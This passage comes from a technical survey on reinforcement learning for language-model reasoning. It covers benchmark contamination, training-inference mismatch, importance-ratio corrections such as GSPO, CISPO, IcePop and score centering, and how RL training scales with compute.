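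Another explanation is that the model has already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A low starting score may also inflate the improvement. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template makes the Qwen base models much less accurate, so some of the gain may come from recovering accuracy lost to an unsuitable prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' tests with R1-Zero's template.

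Other researchers argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and that random rewards harm stronger models less. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this by giving the same answers and the same random rewards to two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later. The outcomes differed, so the model's own state must matter too, not only which answers happened to earn a reward. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

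A gain of 20 points on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm or a reward works. More convincing tests would include a random-reward control, a second model family and problems published after the model's training data was collected. Many results in this and earlier sections, including DAPO's ablation and the A-GRAE table above, come from Qwen2.5 models alone.

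Contamination could also distort the pass@k comparisons, because a base model that has memorised a solution may produce it once in several hundred attempts without being able to work it out. The base model would then appear able to solve more problems than it can. Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since Yue and colleagues also found the pattern with Llama-3.1-8B, and He and colleagues found it with a theorem prover from DeepSeek.

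## Why long runs collapse and how the loss was changed

Longer training may extend what a model can solve, but many long runs collapse first. At ByteDance, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools. In four runs, the model improved for a while, then the gradient exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Some of these runs made only one update per batch, so every answer should have come from the same policy that was being trained. The researchers suspected training-inference mismatch, in which the sampling and training programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens. This mismatch had also appeared in Hugging Face's RLOO runs.

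Such failures now waste much more compute than they did in 2025. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at about 5% of the accelerator-hours of its pretraining. For Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026, the figure is more than 170%. Its reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 accelerators for four weeks.

### Why the sampling policy differs from the trained one

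Sampling programs are built for speed and training programs for computing gradients, so the two do the same calculation differently. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where $(0.5+0.5)+2=3$ but $0.5+(0.5+2)=2$, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2. Even a single program can give different results when it processes more answers at once, because the batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums.

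Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B writes "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "states", the sampling program gave "that" the highest probability, while the training program, with the same weights, gave a colon and a line break a probability of 56%. In another model's training batches, the average difference was small, but the largest reached about 1 in log probability, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

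Lower precision widens the gap. Many teams sample with 8-bit numbers to save time while training with 16-bit ones. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that with this combination, the discrepancy in mixture-of-experts models grows with model size. These models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, which a router selects by score. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order and send the token to a different expert. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Ant Group, measured larger discrepancies in two mixture-of-experts models than in a conventional 4-billion-parameter one. The discrepancies were also more widely spread at later positions in an answer.

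A separate cause is staleness, which arises when the policy changes while answers are still being generated. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's system, in which the trainer periodically publishes new weights and separate sampling machines fetch them. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports that Ant Group's system for the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T sets aside unfinished answers when an update is due and lets the updated policy continue them, so one answer can come from several versions of the policy. This made each training step about 1.5 times as fast. Waiting for every answer would be especially wasteful when training coding agents, because some attempts take minutes and others take hours or days.

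### How small differences multiply

The importance ratio of a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. The table shows how far this product strays from 1 under two simple assumptions. In the first, each token's ratio has an independent random error of about 1%. In the second, every token's ratio is 0.1% too high.

| Tokens in the answer | Typical factor, random 1% errors | Factor, constant 0.1% error | Effective share of the batch |
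|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 37% |
| 65,536 | 13 | $3\times10^{28}$ | 0.14% |

The last column applies to the random errors. Weighting each answer by its ratio lets a few answers dominate, so the batch carries only as much information as a much smaller one. Ring-1T's training sampled 3,840 answers per step, each up to 65,536 tokens long. If all of them had reached that length, the batch would have carried about as much information as five answers.

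Weighting each whole answer by the product of its token ratios is correct on average, but Li and Liu (2025) show that the variance grows exponentially with answer length. Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids the product but introduces a bias, because the ratio corrects for the probability of choosing that token and not for the probability of reaching the text before it (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*).

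### Training without the mismatch

To find out whether rounding differences alone can ruin a run, the researchers behind the Qwen3-8B example built VeXact, a sampling program that uses the training program's own model code and fixes the order of every sum. The two programs then agree to the last bit. The first comparison used plain REINFORCE with one update per batch, so nothing except the mismatch separated the sampling policy from the trained one. These are the rewards for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model:

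| Sampling program | Training reward | AIME 2024 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard program, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| Standard program, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The standard run began to fail after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. A conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

GRPO's importance ratio also needs each token's probability under the old policy. The training program can recompute that probability or use the one the sampling program returned. Both choices failed with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With the sampling program's probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. VeXact kept the reward at about 0.93.

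Recomputing fails because the tokens did not come from the distribution in the denominator. The resulting errors do not cancel because they distort updates for bad answers more than updates for good ones. Using the reported probability fixes the denominator, but the gradient still comes from the training program. A change that raises a token's probability there may not raise it in the sampling program. In the first ten steps of a test on GSM8K, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantages, compared with none under VeXact.

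The KL divergence between the old and new policies is a common warning sign, but in the run with recomputed probabilities it stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The VeXact experiments cover only maths problems, but the GRPO comparison gave similar results when repeated with other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model.

### Four changes to the importance ratio

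Write $\mu$ for the probability that the sampling program gave a token when it drew it. The ratio that would correct both staleness and mismatch has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\rho\,m,\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},\qquad m=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy's probability in the training program. PPO's ratio $\rho$ measures how far the policy has moved, and $m$ measures the mismatch. If $\mu$ replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the denominator, rounding errors alone can trigger PPO's clipping, as they did with RLOO. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) calls this phantom clipping and reports that it prevents training from converging.

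**GSPO** (group sequence policy optimization), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in July 2025, addresses the instability of separate token ratios and token-by-token clipping in long answers. It uses one ratio for the whole answer, but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. *HISPO* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\bar\rho_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|},\qquad J=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\bar\rho_i\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\bar\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right].$$

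If every token becomes 1% more likely, $\bar\rho_i$ is 1.01 at any length. Random errors of 1% mostly average out, moving $\bar\rho_i$ by only about 0.01% over 10,000 tokens. The clipping range is therefore narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the version that Marek and Ryabinin list as the original default. Over 10,000 tokens, the upper limit still allows the product of the token ratios to reach 55. Every token in an answer receives the same weight, and GSPO keeps GRPO's division by answer length.

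GSPO's clipping probably matters more than its weighting. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO's clipping, with and without $\bar\rho_i$ as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising, because $\bar\rho_i$ is very close to 1 for most unclipped answers.

**CISPO**, which MiniMax published in 2025, addresses the loss of gradient from clipped tokens. DAPO only raises the clipping limit, whereas CISPO never removes the gradient. It caps the ratio and treats the capped value as a constant weight. In the form that Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, use, the update for a token is

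$$\hat A_i\;\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu},\,c_{\text{low}},\,c_{\text{high}}\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

**Truncated importance sampling** applies the same idea to the mismatch, but with only an upper limit. It multiplies the token's PPO loss by $\min(m,c)$, commonly with $c=2$. The product $\rho\,m$ has the correct probability in its denominator, and the cap stops a single token from dominating the update.

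**IcePop**, the method behind Ring-1T, treats an extreme value of $m$ as a sign that the token is unreliable and drops it from the gradient. It multiplies the token's clipped loss by

$$M(m)=\begin{cases}m & 0.5\le m\le 5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table shows how much weight each rule would give a token in a good answer if all three used the same ratio to the sampling probability.

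| Ratio | PPO clipping at 1.2 | Truncation at 2 | IcePop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

*Every Step Evolves* tested IcePop on a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters. In relative terms, IcePop raised the starting score of 63% on AIME 2025 by more than 14% and finished 6% ahead of truncated importance sampling. On Ring-1T, gradients and mismatch grew rapidly under plain GRPO, but IcePop kept both under control. The report acknowledges that the numerical differences could still cause instability.

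Some teams discard whole answers when the accumulated mismatch is too large. In the VeXact experiments, combining truncation of single tokens with rejection of whole answers came closest, of the corrections tested, to the run without mismatch. Rejecting answers based on the mismatch $m$ alone worked better than using $\rho\,m$, which also leads to rejections because the policy has learned something. The best thresholds are hard to choose without a mismatch-free run for comparison.

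### Reducing the mismatch at its source

Corrections to the loss discard or distort some information, so it helps to reduce the mismatch itself. One simple option is to change the number format. The common training format, bfloat16, uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction, whereas FP16 uses 5 and 10. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart and FP16 numbers are 0.00098 apart, so FP16 is eight times as fine, but it covers a smaller range of magnitudes. Marek and Ryabinin report that switching the training and sampling programs to FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch without eliminating it. LMSYS instead used 8-bit numbers for both training and sampling, which removed the inconsistency due to quantization and made training faster and more stable.

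Routing replay deals with changing experts. The sampling program records the set $S$ of experts it selected for each token, and the training program uses the same set to compute the layer's output:

$$h(x)=\sum_{e\in S}g_e(x)\,f_e(x),$$

where $f_e$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e$ its weight. A small rounding error can then no longer switch experts between sampling and training, though it can still change the values of $g_e$ and $f_e$.

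VeXact removes the mismatch completely, but it does so by fixing the order of every sum, which rules out some optimisations that speed up sampling. It also does not reduce staleness, which teams accept to keep their accelerators busy.

### Drift and signal

Supervised fine-tuning can learn from another model's answers without a ratio, even though the two models may differ far more than two programs running the same model. Marek and Ryabinin, at Together AI, asked why reinforcement learning is so much more sensitive to such differences. In tests with deliberately mismatched 1.7-billion-parameter models, training on fixed answers was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the sampler received new weights during training, those rewards were the least stable, and rewards with the group mean subtracted were the most stable.

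Their explanation, published in September 2026, starts from a single position in an answer. The sampler draws token $v$ with probability $\mu(v)$, and the trainer computes $g_v=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v)$, which statisticians call the score. If $R$ is the reward or advantage of the finished answer, the average update at that position is

$$\mathbb E_\mu[R\,g]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\mu[R]\;\bar g}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\text{Cov}_\mu(R,g)}_{\text{signal}},\qquad \bar g=\sum_v\mu(v)\,g_v.$$

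Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. When the sampler and trainer differ, the drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler regardless of which tokens those were. There is no drift when the two agree, because $\bar g$ is then zero.

Suppose the next token can be A or B, and both always earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but the sampler gives A 51%. In the one-parameter policy from earlier examples, $g$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the average update is $0.51\times0.5-0.49\times0.5=0.01$ in favour of A. The trainer would stop at 51% if the sampler stayed there, but the sampler copies the trainer's new weights after every step, and its error again puts A's probability one percentage point above the trainer's. At a learning rate of 1, A's probability would reach 90% after about 220 steps.

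Subtracting the group mean shrinks this drift but does not remove it. The advantages average zero over all the answers to a prompt, but they do not average zero after a particular piece of text. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and A and B appear both after a promising beginning with an 80% success rate and after a poor one with 20%. With the same one-point mismatch, the drift is:

| Beginning of the answer | Rewards of 1 and 0 | Group mean subtracted |
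|---|---|---|
| Promising | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Poor | 0.002 | −0.003 |

The trainer now moves toward the sampler after the promising beginning and away from it after the poor one. An exact critic would remove this drift by subtracting the expected reward at each position, which is relevant to the return of critics in asynchronous training. Exact importance ratios also remove the drift, but capping or masking them brings some of it back.

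Score centering removes the drift without either, by subtracting the average score:

$$R\,(g_v-\bar g).$$

In the first example, $\bar g$ is 0.01, so the centred scores are 0.49 for A and −0.51 for B. Their average under the sampler is $0.51\times0.49-0.49\times0.51=0$. The average update is then the covariance, still measured over the sampler's tokens rather than the trainer's. With a capped or masked ratio $w$, score centering can use $R\,(w_vg_v-\mathbb E_\mu[w\,g])$.

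The exact correction needs the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 152,000, would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximate the rest with the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. The approximation added less than 1% to the running time and matched the exact correction in their tests.

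### From 0.6 to 30 billion parameters

Marek and Ryabinin compared the corrections by adding each one to the same REINFORCE objective with a group-mean baseline. They first trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a number puzzle, and added fixed random noise to the sampler's weights. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the lowest noise level but collapsed after about 180 steps at the next level and 40 at the highest. Only score centering, alone or combined with truncation or masking, remained stable at the highest level.

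Further experiments with the same small model compared two causes that are more realistic. When the sampler used 8-bit integers, score centering again did best, alone or in combination with other methods. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, the combinations did better than score centering alone. Runs that used the clipping of PPO or DAPO did not collapse with these delayed updates, but they did under quantization and weight noise. Clipping was designed for ratios that change because the policy changes, and rounding errors behave differently.

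In the largest tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on maths problems. The table gives the accuracy of the answers sampled at the end of training. The cache mentioned in the second and third rows stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Sampler | No correction | IcePop's mask | Truncation | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | similar | similar | similar |
| With a 4-bit cache | collapsed | collapsed late | 51% | 52% |
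| 8-bit integers, 4-bit cache | below 5% | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

These runs therefore give no reason to prefer any correction under mild mismatch. Score centering had a clear advantage only at an extreme level of quantization. Marek and Ryabinin chose such severe settings because drift accumulates slowly, and they argue that mild mismatch would cause the same failures over longer runs. That is plausible, but the tests do not establish it. The models' answers were also short, at most 512 tokens for the small model and 1,024 for the large one, and most of the weaker methods were run only once at 30 billion parameters.

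### Where score centering is redundant and where it fails

In October 2026, Han and Hu examined when both kinds of centring are necessary. If each answer has a single weight, subtracting the average weighted score $c$ of whole answers changes nothing once the group mean is in place:

$$\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)(Y_i-c)=\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)\,Y_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is the weighted score of answer $i$. The constant disappears because the advantages sum to zero. When each token has its own capped weight, the average scores depend on the text before each token. Their sum differs from answer to answer and no longer cancels, so score centering is necessary to avoid a bias.

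Han and Hu therefore advise against score centering with whole-answer weights. However, their proof is about subtracting one constant per prompt, whereas Marek and Ryabinin subtract a different average at every position. Exact whole-answer ratios leave no drift to remove, but capped ratios can leave drift at individual positions, and the proof does not rule out that correcting it there helps.

In November 2026, Bai and colleagues found that score centering often fails on tasks where an agent acts in an environment, because it evaluates a token by how answers turned out when the old policy continued them. In Crafter, a survival game, collecting a resource may look worthless because the old policy rarely used the resource, though the current policy would. Neither score centering nor a token's own ratio corrects for this difference in how the policies continue.

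Their remedy adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the sampler. With $w$ as the capped ratio, the update at each position is

$$\hat A\,\big(w_vg_v-\mathbb E_\mu[w\,g]\big)-\beta\,\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu).$$

Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this one refers to the policy that sampled the data, so it does not stop the model from moving far over a whole run. Bai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a sampler that received new weights every 64 steps. These are the average scores over three runs on four of their six tasks:

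| Method | WebShop | AppWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ratios (CISPO's update) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Importance ratios with PPO clipping | 74.8 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Score centering with truncation | 52.2 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| The same with the KL penalty | 74.8 | 14.0 | 18.1 | 14.2 |

The combination with the penalty did best or tied for best on all six. PPO clipping with an importance ratio beat score centering with truncation on five of the six, so the ranking from the quantization tests does not hold for agents with stale data.

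Software engineering gave a less consistent result. These are scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from one run per setting:

| Method | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated ratios | 52.3 | 51.5 |
| Score centering with truncation | 59.1 | 36.0 |
| Score centering with the penalty | 61.1 | 47.9 |
| Score centering with both | 54.8 | 54.5 |

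Adding the penalty to score centering with truncation reduced performance at the lower learning rate. At the higher rate, it improved performance a lot, but only to 3 points above truncation alone.

Bai and colleagues also question approximating $\bar g$ from the 128 most likely tokens. They instead estimated it from random draws from the sampler, which is correct on average, and every version they tested scored higher than the approximation. Their maths runs allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens, 16 times Marek and Ryabinin's limit, so a small bias could build up over more tokens. The maths comparisons had only one run per method, but the Countdown comparisons had three and also favoured random draws.

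### What developers use and what they dispute

Researchers broadly agree that the two programs give different probabilities, that long answers and expert routing make this worse, and that reducing the difference at its source is worthwhile. They disagree about how large the difference can be before a run becomes unstable. Marek and Ryabinin cite one team that found 8-bit sampling stable with token ratios alone. Microsoft's developers saw runs diverge even though they sampled in 16 bits and tried to minimise the difference.

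Researchers also dispute the role of rounding. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem instead of a fixed numerical error. It reports that the mismatch grows along with gradient noise, that importance sampling may fail in long runs, and that lowering the learning rate on a suitable schedule keeps the mismatch under control. *Every Step Evolves* proves that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a constant factor per step. Growth of 1% per step would double it about every 70 steps. These findings are consistent with the VeXact experiments if rounding starts the mismatch and the updates amplify it. In that case, either better arithmetic or smaller updates could prevent a collapse.

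Developers have not settled on a standard remedy. According to Liu, Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses their method of masking whole answers. According to the VeXact paper, DeepSeek-V4 includes faster versions of the routines that fix the order of sums. Zhao and colleagues list GLM 5 and ERNIE-4.5-VL as users of IcePop. They also list Kimi-K2.5, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2, but only because those models' reports cite the method. By December 2026, Lambert had named StableReinforce, from the training service Tinker, and the model Ripple-65B as adopters of score centering. Most of these reports of adoption come from the methods' inventors, and a developer's choice of one method does not show that the others would have failed.

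## Controlled comparisons and scaling curves

Published scores are not enough to rank PPO, RLOO, GRPO and DAPO, because the runs behind them differ in much more than the algorithm. In DeepSeek's experiments, one starting model reached 22% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and another reached 78%. Training problems, batch sizes and tuning effort also vary. The length limit during testing matters too. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Yongsheng Lian tested one already trained 950-million-parameter model on MATH500 with different limits. It scored 52.2% with 2,500 tokens per answer and 73.4% with 16,000, a gap about as large as DAPO's gain over plain GRPO on AIME.

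Small benchmarks give noisy scores. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and sampling 32 answers to each reduces the noise from sampling but not from the choice of problems. If a model always solves half of all such problems and never solves the rest, its score on a random set of 30 has a standard deviation of 9 points. Comparing two models on the same problems cancels much of this noise, but comparing scores on different years' tests does not.

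### Testing the techniques separately

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested common techniques in a single codebase. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both the base versions and the aligned versions, which had already been through post-training. Every run used PPO's clipped loss without a critic, batches of 1,024 answers and a set of 5,000 easy, medium or hard maths problems. Accuracy on six maths benchmarks depended heavily on the type of model:

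| Technique | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clipping limit | Little effect on entropy, sometimes lower accuracy | Slower loss of entropy, higher accuracy |
| Averaging the loss over tokens | Faster learning, higher accuracy | Usually worse than averaging within each answer |

The aligned models gained only about 2% from training, so the comparisons in the last column rest on small differences.

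The clipping result seems to contradict DAPO, where clip-higher helped a base model. The number of updates may explain the difference. The settings in *Tricks or Traps?* imply one update per batch, and clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models. DAPO made 16 updates per batch, which gives the policy more opportunity to reach the clipping limit. Among the aligned models, the smaller one kept improving as the upper clipping setting was raised to 0.32, the highest tested, while the larger one did best at DAPO's 0.28.

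Overlong filtering, which leaves cut-off answers out of the loss, helped a lot at a limit of 8,000 tokens but little at 20,000. Many of the answers cut off at the lower limit contained sensible but unfinished reasoning, while more of those cut off at the higher limit were stuck in endless repetition. This fits verl's report that most of DAPO's experiments, which allowed 20,480 tokens, did not use the filter.

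Normalisation worked best when it subtracted the group's mean reward and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose a batch has two groups of eight answers, one with four correct and one with a single correct answer. GRPO gives the correct answers advantages of 1 in the first group and 2.65 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation of all 16 rewards gives 1.08 and 1.89 instead. Every advantage in the batch has the same divisor, so the relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO. Removing the division made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all answers soon earned the same reward and even the batch's standard deviation became very small. It made little difference on hard problems.

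Liu, Liu and colleagues combined this normalisation with averaging over tokens and called the result Lite PPO. It beat GRPO and DAPO on the base models, and at 4 billion parameters both collapsed soon after peaking. The comparison somewhat favours Lite PPO, because the researchers had chosen its two parts from tests on the same models and benchmarks. They also caution that other model families may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a small base model can be trained well without most of DAPO's additions.

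### PPO, GRPO and DAPO on one puzzle

Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the number puzzle Countdown and then tested it on four general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

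PPO and GRPO score too close together to rank. DAPO's lead on GSM8K is 2.5 points, and with about 1,300 test problems, the sampling error of each score is about 1.4 points. Its lead on MMLU-Pro is better supported because that test is much larger, but the table doesn't show how much the scores would change in a second training run.

Groups of four answers worked better than groups of two, but increasing the size to eight added little for GRPO. This matches the earlier calculation that a group baseline improves slowly beyond four answers. The KL penalty worked best at coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01. Lower values did not help, and the 0.04 used in DeepSeekMath clearly reduced accuracy.

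Dynamic sampling, the largest single contributor in DAPO's published ablation, raised the training objective here but not accuracy on the puzzle. Accuracy peaked at about step 75, after which the run without dynamic sampling did better. This result and verl's reruns, where the gain from dynamic sampling fell from 8 points to 2, suggest that the gain depends on the setting. A small model on a single puzzle may have had enough mixed groups without dynamic sampling. This is likelier than Lian's suggestion that dynamic sampling may remove the correct answers to a prompt and so reinforce the best of the bad ones, because DAPO's procedure keeps or discards whole groups. The benchmark results do not include DAPO with dynamic sampling, so the comparison covers only the puzzle.

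### Fitting a curve to a training run

A comparison at one point in training can also mislead because the method that leads early may level off first. This matters more as runs use more compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, close to Lambert's estimate of about 5% for R1. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Beam's reinforcement learning, as noted earlier, used more compute than its pretraining. Developers can hardly repeat a run of that size for each candidate algorithm, so it helps to predict the outcome from shorter runs.

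Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 accelerator-hours on this problem, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems. They held out 1,000 problems similar to the training data and measured the pass rate on them every 100 steps. They then fitted the curve

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$ and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it rises. A better method can raise the ceiling or reach the same ceiling sooner.

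Two of their fits show why the distinction matters. With batches of 768 answers, the ceiling was 61.0% and the midpoint about 2,500 hours. With batches of 2,048, the ceiling was 64.5% and the midpoint about 10,900 hours. If both start at 30%, an assumed figure, the curves give:

| Accelerator-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 58% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
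| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A researcher who stopped at 16,000 hours, already a long run by academic standards, would choose the batch size that eventually loses.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

The tests started from GRPO without a KL penalty and with DAPO's separate clipping limits. Two changes raised the fitted ceiling by a large margin. One replaced DAPO's loss with GSPO or CISPO, both described in the previous section. The other computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both the sampling and the training program, which reduces the mismatch between them. On its own, this second change raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

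Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit also raised the ceiling up to an optimum, after which the ceiling fell. CISPO gave nearly the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO was similarly insensitive to its clipping limits once they were the right size, but some of its runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint solved this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger one.

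Performance was similar whether advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, by the batch's standard deviation, or not at all, as in Dr. GRPO. Continuously updating the model's weights on the sampling machines, instead of generating a large batch and then training on it in several steps, mainly saved time because fewer machines sat idle.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. It uses CISPO's loss, 32-bit final layers, continuous updates and batch-level normalisation. It drops groups with identical rewards without replacing them, and permanently removes any prompt that the policy has solved at least 90% of the time. It also interrupts overlong reasoning with an instruction to give the final answer. They then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 hours. Every version reached the same ceiling to within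 the 2-point error margin. Restoring DAPO's loss, for instance, only made the curve less steep, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77.

The ceiling depends on the whole recipe, because changing the loss made a large difference in a weak recipe and almost none in a strong one. The early tests lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 hours, and the fits left out the first 1,500, so a three-parameter curve was fitted to roughly 17 measurements. These ceiling estimates are less certain than those from the 16,000-hour runs. The 32-bit fix, however, helped again in the full recipe when the researchers trained Scout, a Llama 4 mixture-of-experts model.

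Larger changes in scale moved the ceiling even in the full recipe:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling | Midpoint, accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 16 answers per prompt | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Batch of 2,048 answers | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |
| 8 answers per prompt, same total batch | 58.5% | 2,542 |
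| 32 answers per prompt, same total batch | 59.5% | 2,936 |

Scout surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used. The choice of starting model again mattered more than any choice of loss.

Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with recipes modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, and the GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 hours as more answers hit the length limit. In their experience, a run usually became unstable once 10–15% of its answers were cut off.

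This ranking is weaker evidence about the losses than it seems. Of the four rivals, only MiniMax's recipe included the 32-bit fix, which had by itself lifted the baseline to ScaleRL's ceiling of 61%. The DAPO version also differed slightly from the original. It dropped uniform groups from a larger batch instead of sampling replacements, and its upper clipping setting was 0.26 instead of 0.28.

### How far the forecasts reach

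For the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extrapolated it to 100,000. The run followed the forecast closely. Forecasts for Scout, from 16,000 hours to 45,000, and for the shorter runs, from 8,000 to 16,000, also held.

The tests were easier than the number of hours suggests. According to the fitted curve, the largest run had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The forecast therefore covered a rise of at most 3 points, whatever the starting level, with an error margin of 2 points on the ceiling. The result is better evidence that the run stayed stable than that the formula is exactly right. The choice of formula still matters, because a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

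The curve also predicts performance only on problems like those in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted this type of curve and a simpler one, in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The curves predicted performance later in training better for some training mixtures and test subjects than for others. They also trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse, which a curve fitted to scores on held-out maths problems would not show.

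### More prompts, more answers or more steps

A fixed budget of sampled answers can go toward more prompts per step, more answers per prompt or more steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, wrote the budget as

$$C=B_p\cdot n\cdot M,$$

with $B_p$ prompts per step, $n$ answers to each and $M$ steps. They spent about 120,000 accelerator-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on easy problems, which it initially solved 30–60% of the time, or on hard ones, which it solved at most 6% of the time.

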